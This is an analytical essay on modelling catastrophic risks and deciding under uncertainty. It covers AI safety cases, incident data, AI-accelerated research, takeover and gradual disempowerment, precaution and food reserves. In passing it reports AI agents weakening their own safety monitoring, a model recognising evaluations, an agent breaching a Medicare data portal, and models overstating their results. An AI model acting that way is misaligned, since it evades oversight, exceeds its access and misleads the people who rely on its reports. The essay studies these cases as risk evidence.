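Evidence also gets scarcer as the possible harm grows. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that incident data on biological weapons is limited, so most estimates have to come from expert judgement. For loss of control over AI, a baseline without AI makes no sense, and SaferAI is trying a more qualitative approach.

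*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list what AI risk models lack. Most models treat their parameters as independent, although a system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Estimating how the parameters are linked quickly becomes unmanageable, since five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Most models also assume that defenders never adapt.

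Workshop participants thought that many of these models in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because any set of scenarios covers only part of the danger. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high and may help compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

Validation is the hardest gap to fill. Flood modellers can compare their results with flood records, but catastrophe models are meant to help prevent the events that would supply such records. Researchers can still test individual steps in a model. For example, they can give an AI system to some novices but not others, and compare the difference in performance with what the model assumes for that step. Jackson and colleagues also suggest running several models with different structures. Two models may disagree about the yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. This agreement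 is weaker evidence the more the models share. If they use the same test scores and the same experts, they can all be wrong in the same way, as a million runs of World3 could be.

### Harms that nobody has listed

A risk model can include only scenarios that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for thinking of more. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. An agency adds the result to a running total, publishes it and commissions the next story.

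The idea comes from the US programme for terrorism insurance, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day, the weight of explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind. Nothing like it had ever happened, but the detail let insurers look up which buildings and workers they covered.

Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst loses by skipping the exercise. If a type of event happens λ times a year and costs ξ on average, and the analyst has a probability π of thinking of it anyway, then

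expected yearly loss overlooked = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

If an event happens once in 500 years and costs $1 trillion, an analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it overlooks an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $1.4 billion a year.

The formula assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average. This is a strong assumption for events nobody has seen, given that a change of wording shifted one survey's answer about extinction by a factor of 750,000. The chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is also practically zero, so underwriters have to decide how wide a class of similar events each story represents. If two classes overlap, the total counts some losses twice. The routine seems more dependable for finding scenarios than for estimating their risk. Even then, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, people who have imagined fifty catastrophes may become too confident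 that they have considered all the possibilities.

### Safety cases

Companies that want to use a system need a list of its dangers and an argument that it is safe. A safety case is such an argument, backed by evidence, for a particular system in a particular use. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from a risk model, which traces the routes from a hazard to harm. A safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and supports it with smaller claims, so it can be persuasive without covering every route. They recommend using risk models as part of the evidence.

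OpenAI described its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It has introduced safety cases and requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before the model is released. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

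Engineers can measure those 35 seconds and repeat the measurement after every change. It is much harder to test whether 35 seconds is soon enough to be safe, because that depends on how much a system could do in that time and on how long people take to notice a problem and give the order.

A strong safety case requires very high confidence in each of its claims. If it depends on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, there is only a 90% chance that all ten hold. To reach 99.9% overall, each claim has to be about 99.99% certain. Ruling out even a low failure rate also takes many tests. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratories, n tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 such tests, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses.

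US aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can't test a new aircraft for that long, so they estimate its failure rate from what they know about its parts. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance, combine such probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst failures. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, because they only partly understand the inner workings of the systems that training produces.

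The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. According to OpenAI's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

### What incidents can show

Failures in real use avoid that problem. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government did not hear of it until September.

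A single case is enough to refute the claim that a kind of failure never happens outside the laboratory. It can also show which safeguard failed and how long people took to notice. But researchers can't calculate a failure rate from nineteen cases without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and what share of failures anyone detected. If use doubles and staff become twice as likely to spot and report a failure, reports will quadruple with no change in the risk per task. Jackson and colleagues add that developers may highlight successes over failures, and that it is often unclear how much an AI system contributed to an incident. Their workshop pointed to a remedy from aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system because companies were reluctant to share data with their regulator.

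Inferring anything about much larger failures is harder still. Steinhardt could extrapolate from small epidemics to large ones because a large epidemic is a small one that kept spreading. We don't know whether an AI takeover would be a larger version of the Medicare breach. A takeover would require a system to pursue a harmful aim over a long time, with enough ability to succeed, while people failed to stop it. The published cases are evidence that AI systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a system would sustain a harmful aim, have the ability to achieve it, or avoid being stopped.

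Knowing why an incident happened would help researchers more than a longer list of incidents. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), ABC News reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Better training might fix over-persistence, but if the agents were trying to avoid supervision, the behaviour would become more dangerous as their abilities grew.

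A long period without a serious incident is also less reassuring for AI than for aircraft. Companies replace their models every few months, so much of the safety record comes from systems that nobody uses any more.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

Evidence from today's systems would go out of date very quickly if AI began to speed up its own development. The argument is that better AI does better AI research, which produces the next improvement sooner. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before:

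12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

Mathematically, capability becomes infinite after five years. In practice, something such as chips or electricity would run out first, but ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take only 54 months. If each doubling instead takes 1.1 times as long as the last, ten doublings take 191 months, or nearly 16 years, and progress keeps slowing.

The ratio depends on a race between faster research and harder problems:

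ratio = growth in the work each doubling needs ÷ growth in research speed

If each doubling of capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the next doubling needs 1.2 times as much work because the easy ideas are gone, the next doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last and progress accelerates. If it needs 1.65 times as much work, it takes 1.1 times as long and progress slows. Two people can therefore agree that AI speeds up research and still disagree about whether progress will accelerate.

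Some of the work may not speed up, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. If every doubling of capability included at least 2.4 months of waiting, infinitely many doublings could not fit into a finite time. Capability could still double almost five times a year, which is far too fast for most legislatures to keep up with. Capability also has no natural unit, so anyone who claims that the doublings are getting shorter has to specify which measure is doubling.

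In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested part of the argument. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but neither fully solved the task and both already knew of the human method.

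This is good evidence that the first two models could not replace the researchers who found that method. But the test covers only one method, and it is hard to reuse because later models learn the answer in training. An earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

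Other results are much more favourable to AI and show that it can invent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, called the proof's construction completely new.

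In each of these successes, the system could use a score or a proof checker to check whether an attempt had worked. Choosing what to attempt seems harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, they scored near or below chance.

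Whether the ratio is above or below 1 may therefore depend on how much of AI research people can turn into automatically scored problems. Overall progress doesn't yet show which it is. Epoch AI's combined index of test results had been rising by about 14 points a year, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above both the previous record of 169 and the earlier trend. A single high score could be the start of an acceleration or just an ordinary good release.

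### A sudden takeover or a slow loss of control

In the sudden scenario, AI research accelerates, one system or group of systems becomes far more capable than anything people can use against it, and it takes control before governments understand what is happening. Testing before release is especially important in this scenario because people may be unable to correct a mistake afterward.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes this decisive risk from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. The harms build up slowly, but the collapse may be quick, as with a tipping point. Testing AI systems one at a time could miss this risk entirely, because each system might pass even if their combined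 effects caused the collapse.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe with no sudden stage. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, these institutions depend less on people, and people lose influence over them. No AI system has to seek power or disobey anyone for this to happen. The relevant evidence would come from economics and politics, for example whether people's share of income is falling, or whether officials can still overrule automated decisions and often do.

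In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep growing quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capability. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

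Their argument is strongest for effects that require adoption, which may be most of AI's effects. A hospital or a ministry can't reorganise itself as fast as a company can release a model, which would slow both gradual disempowerment and the benefits of AI. The argument is weaker for harms that don't require adoption, which may include the worst ones. The agent that breached the Medicare portal did not have to wait for the Australian government to adopt it, and a criminal with a capable model wouldn't have to wait either. Competition can also make institutions adopt AI before they are ready.

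### What other fields can borrow

Several of these techniques don't require testing the hazard. Risk modelers can plant a few false numbers in a model to see whether reviewers notice them. They can also record the evidence behind each assumption and decide in advance what new information should make them reconsider it, as Jackson and colleagues recommend. Estimating a risk with and without one change, such as a new technology, also works for pandemics and nuclear war, as long as there is some baseline.

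Planners in any field can choose scenarios more systematically. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note that 12 of 15 scenarios in an American set for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed planners' view of what the country needed. They instead choose three yes-or-no properties, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. Volcanologists or food planners could quickly do the same.

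Repeated trials require a hazard that people can start, contain and stop. Some other dangers have parts that meet this condition. Engineers can test a nuclear warning system with false signals, and laboratories can measure how often their protective equipment fails, but nobody can rehearse the decisions of frightened leaders in a real war. AI is also only partly testable. Developers can test today's model, but the catastrophe might come from its successor, or from how millions of people and institutions respond to it.

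## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Governments have to decide what to forbid and how much to spend on protection long before anyone can reliably estimate how likely these catastrophes are. Analysts have proposed several rules for making such choices. Each works well under some conditions but leads to poor or even absurd decisions under others.

### When the worst cases dominate the average

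The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is $10 billion, so the programme is worth its cost even if the analyst has overstated that benefit by a factor of nine.

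The rule fails when the rarest outcomes dominate the total. Suppose each disaster in a series is a tenth as likely as the one before. If each is also five times as bad, their contributions run 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and add up to 2. If each is twenty times as bad, they run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total depends on where the analyst stops adding.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) argued that climate change may be a case of this kind. His "dismal theorem" combines two ideas. First, people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and the true spread may be larger than it looks. If the spread is estimated from ten measurements around a known average, the chance of a result five standard deviations too high is about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million on a bell curve whose spread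 is known. Second, money matters more to people the poorer they are, so losing nearly everything is far worse than a series of ordinary losses. In Weitzman's model, as disasters get worse, their harm grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the expected loss has no limit. More data make the extremes less likely but never make the expected loss finite.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman capped the loss by putting a value on the survival of civilisation. If that value is V times a year's consumption and the chance of catastrophe is p, his assumptions imply that people should give up this share of their consumption to remove the danger:

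share = pV ÷ (1 + pV)

For a 0.5% chance, the share is 33% if V is 100 (roughly what economists use for one person's life), 83% if V is 1,000, and 98% if V is 10,000. Nobody knows the right V, so the cap replaces infinity with a nearly arbitrary number. Weitzman accepted this, but thought economists should have to justify leaving the extremes out of their calculations.

William Nordhaus, the economist who had criticised World3, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) pointed out that someone with unlimited aversion to ruin would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit. He also used output data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to check whether economic disasters are extreme enough for the theorem to apply. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases,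 but larger falls became rare too quickly for the expected loss to be infinite at normal levels of risk aversion.

That evidence has the same weakness as the record of past collapses, since every country in the data had functioning neighbours. Nordhaus's better argument was that a decision depends on how much difference a policy would make, and Weitzman's model contains no policies. For example, if nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their expected harm would be irrelevant to choosing between defences, even if it were infinite.

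The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern think Nordhaus makes the opposite mistake. They told The Intercept that his work does not deal properly with extreme climate risks, and that "we cannot pretend" to know the probabilities.

Philosophers have a more general version of the worry about tiny chances. Suppose you are certain of some good outcome, and someone offers you a 99% chance of one a thousand times better. Refusing seems timid. But if you accept 1,000 such offers in a row, each cutting the chance by another 1%, you end up with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of something unimaginably good and otherwise nothing. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh such gambles has at least one of three unpleasant features. It is reckless enough to give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something vast, it is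 so timid that it can reject an enormous gain to avoid a slight increase in risk, or it denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A simple way to avoid the paradox is to ignore very small probabilities, but the result then depends on how one divides up time. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war is about 1 in 36,500 per day. Someone who ignored every risk below 1 in 10,000 would have to consider the yearly risk, but could ignore the daily risk every day for a lifetime. The paradox matters most for colliders and for arguments about trillions of future people. It is less relevant to nuclear war or AI, where many published estimates are large enough to justify action without counting future people.

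### Precaution, and who has to prove safety

Another approach, the precautionary principle, is to act against serious threats without waiting for reliable probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further, calling for precautions even where cause and effect are not fully established.

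In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) called the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing" because regulation and inaction can both cause harm. Suppose a new technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe but would cut the chance of a different catastrophe from 4% to 2%. Allowing it lowers the total risk from 4% to about 3%, so banning it as a precaution would make people less safe. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet raises the same difficulty, since both using it and refusing it might end in disaster.

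*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a narrower rule, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst cases. This rule is easiest to defend when the precaution is cheap and carries no catastrophic risk of its own, as with searching the sky for asteroids. A stricter rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Maximin needs no probabilities, but it gives no guidance if every option could end in extinction, and it can justify ruinous spending against a danger that hardly anyone believes in.

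Strong versions of the principle also put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. There is a good case for this when the harm would be global and permanent. Developers usually know more about their product than the public does, and they receive much of the benefit, while the people they endanger could not claim compensation afterwards. But no number of successful tests can prove that something is completely safe, so regulators have to say in advance how much evidence is enough. They also have to apply the rule to existing activities. Otherwise a new type of power station might have to prove its safety while older and dirtier ones keep running.

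Weitzman suggests that the burden should depend on what people already know. He was less worried about genetically modified crops than about the climate, because countless genetic combinations have arisen in nature over millions of years and wild plants have survived the competition. He could find no precedent for adding so much greenhouse gas to the air so quickly.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden cost, because it prevents people from using what they learn later. Suppose an act gains 20 but has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. Acting now is worth

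20 − 0.10 × 150 = +5

This looks worthwhile. But if a delay costing 4 would reveal whether the danger is real, people could go ahead only if it is not. Waiting is then worth

0.90 × 20 − 4 = +14

Waiting is better by 9, even though acting now has a positive expected value. In this example it would be worth paying up to 13 for the delay.

Waiting loses its advantage if people learn too little during the delay. Suppose the delay has a chance d of revealing a real danger and never gives a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 1 + 13d, which beats acting now only if d is above about 31%. Detecting a decline in the Atlantic circulation might take decades of measurement, so a five-year delay for further study would probably reveal little.

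Delay can also be dangerous. If the act would protect people from another hazard, and waiting exposes them to a 5% chance of losing 200, then waiting adds an expected loss of 10 and its net value falls to 4. In AI development, a company that pauses alone may also learn less than it hopes if its competitors continue and change the situation.

It isn't always obvious which choice keeps more options open. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn". For climate change, cutting emissions early preserves the option of a cooler planet, because some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries. But Weitzman points out that money spent on clean technology could not be recovered if the technology turned out to be unnecessary. Analysts therefore have to compare two irreversible losses, and the environmental loss may not be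 the larger one.

### Plans that work in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed robust decision making for cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts begin with a plan and use a computer model to simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They define failure, look for the combinations of conditions that cause it, and revise the plan. Then they compare the revised versions and choose one that does tolerably well across most of the futures.

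An example with invented numbers shows how this rule differs from the others. A country is deciding how much food to store. The table gives the cost of each plan plus any damage, in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Normal harvests | One failed harvest | Failed harvest and export bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Six-month reserve | 10 | 15 | 90 |
| Two-year reserve | 60 | 60 | 65 |

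Under maximin, the two-year reserve is best because its worst result is only 65. The six-month reserve, however, is never more than 25 worse than the best plan for the future that occurs. The two-year reserve can be 60 worse, because it wastes that much if harvests are normal, and having no reserve can be 135 worse. An analyst who wants tolerable results in every future would choose six months.

The analyst can also calculate which probabilities would change the decision. If the middle column is ignored, the six-month reserve is better than none when the chance of a failed harvest with export bans is above about 8%. Two experts who put that chance at 15% and 50% can therefore agree to build the reserve.

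The method fails if the model leaves out an important scenario. For example, a thousand simulations of bad harvests won't show what happens if someone bombs the grain stores. As with World3, the share of runs that end badly isn't the probability of a bad outcome. People who disagree about how much loss is tolerable may still choose different plans.

Relatively few risk managers seem to use such methods. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) reviewed about 370 publications and found that conventional probability methods still predominate. They say robust decision making is useful under severe uncertainty, but leave it out of their main comparison because it only partly fits everyday risk management.

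### An official assessment without a ranking

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the government to assess six hazards, and RAND carried out the assessment. Lempert co-wrote the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). The table shows its conclusions about each hazard.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Trend over the next decade |
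|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Steady or falling |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Steady or falling |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Rising |
| AI | No figure | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

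The climate figure is far less alarming than Weitzman's estimate of a roughly 5% chance of warming above 10°C, though his estimate covers about two centuries. Weitzman averaged the extreme results of 22 studies, and Nordhaus objected that this exaggerates the danger if the studies are partly independent.

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. They would have little confidence in any estimate for several of the hazards, even one from a structured survey of experts, because the evidence is so sparse. They also thought a single scale would hide more than it revealed, because an eruption and an AI failure arise in different ways. Instead they described how each catastrophe could unfold, what it would do to people, ecosystems and institutions, and where someone could intervene. Planners can use these descriptions to test existing policies and to decide in advance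 what new evidence should make them change course.

They recommended more research, international cooperation, and regular use of risk assessments. They wanted governments to draw up plans now for hazards with adequate evidence, and wanted adaptable plans for hazards where research cannot settle the uncertainty.

This was a reasonable way to handle AI, given how far apart expert estimates are. But an official could not tell from the assessment whether to spend another billion dollars on vaccines or asteroid telescopes. It lists possible measures, from stockpiling food to pausing AI development, without their costs. Its entry for recovering from an AI catastrophe is also too pessimistic. Willis and colleagues marked it "not applicable" because the possible outcomes are so uncertain. Yet their main concerns include AI making pandemics and nuclear war more likely, and medical supplies or food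 stocks would help in those disasters whatever caused them.

Economists have tried to estimate some of the missing values. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), from National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, estimates the benefit of halving all catastrophic risks that are not purely natural over the next century, and finds it substantial. The main version of the analysis gives people in the distant future the same weight as people today. The benefit is smaller with a positive discount rate, which gives later years less weight.

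The choice of discount rate can matter more than any evidence about the hazards. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, and humanity could otherwise expect another million years. If every year counts equally, the programme is worth 5,000 years of human existence. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the whole future is worth only about 33 present years, and the programme is worth 0.17 years, or 30,000 times less. But even 0.17 years of the world's output is about $17 trillion. That supports Shulman and Thornley's view (2025, cited in the Taiwanese study) that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on these risks. The assumption that some affordable programme would halve the risk is the weaker part of such calculations.

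### Measures that help across a wide range of probabilities

Some measures are worth taking even if estimates of the danger are wrong by a factor of a hundred. Food reserves are one example, because they would help after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a breakdown of trade.

A person needs about 225 kilograms of grain a year to get 2,100 calories a day. A year's supply for everyone would be about 1.8 billion tonnes, around 60% of a year's world cereal harvest, and would cost roughly $460 billion at $250 a tonne. Buying that much quickly would raise prices and could cause hunger, but spreading the purchase over twenty years would take about 3% of each harvest. Suppose that storing the grain and replacing it as it ages costs $50 billion a year, and that the reserve would save a billion lives in a disaster.

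| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $50,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | $5 million |

Rich countries often pay several million dollars per life saved through safety rules, and by that standard the reserve is worthwhile in every row. However, the best health programmes in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000. To compete with that, the reserve needs a yearly risk of about 1%. The case for it therefore still depends on a probability, but a rough estimate is enough. A smaller reserve would cost less and might save more lives per dollar, since it would mainly feed people while they switched to hardier crops and ate the grain now fed to animals. None of this would help much if an AI system had taken control of the food supply.

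Layered defences also work without precise estimates. For a pandemic, the layers might be safer laboratories, early detection, fast vaccine production and stocks of protective equipment. If the layers fail independently, halving the failure rate of any one halves the total risk, whether the chance of an outbreak is 10% or 0.01%. Planners should therefore start with the layer cheapest to improve, though how much to spend in total still depends on the size of the risk. Fixing a shared weakness, such as reliance on one power supply, may be worth more than adding another layer.

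Extra layers of protection can also create new dangers. Willis and colleagues list attacking an enemy's weapons, to limit the damage they can do, among the measures against nuclear war. Preparing for such attacks may save lives if war comes, but it also gives the rival country a reason to fire first. Stored food and medicine are much less threatening, though they still cost money that people could spend on existing problems.
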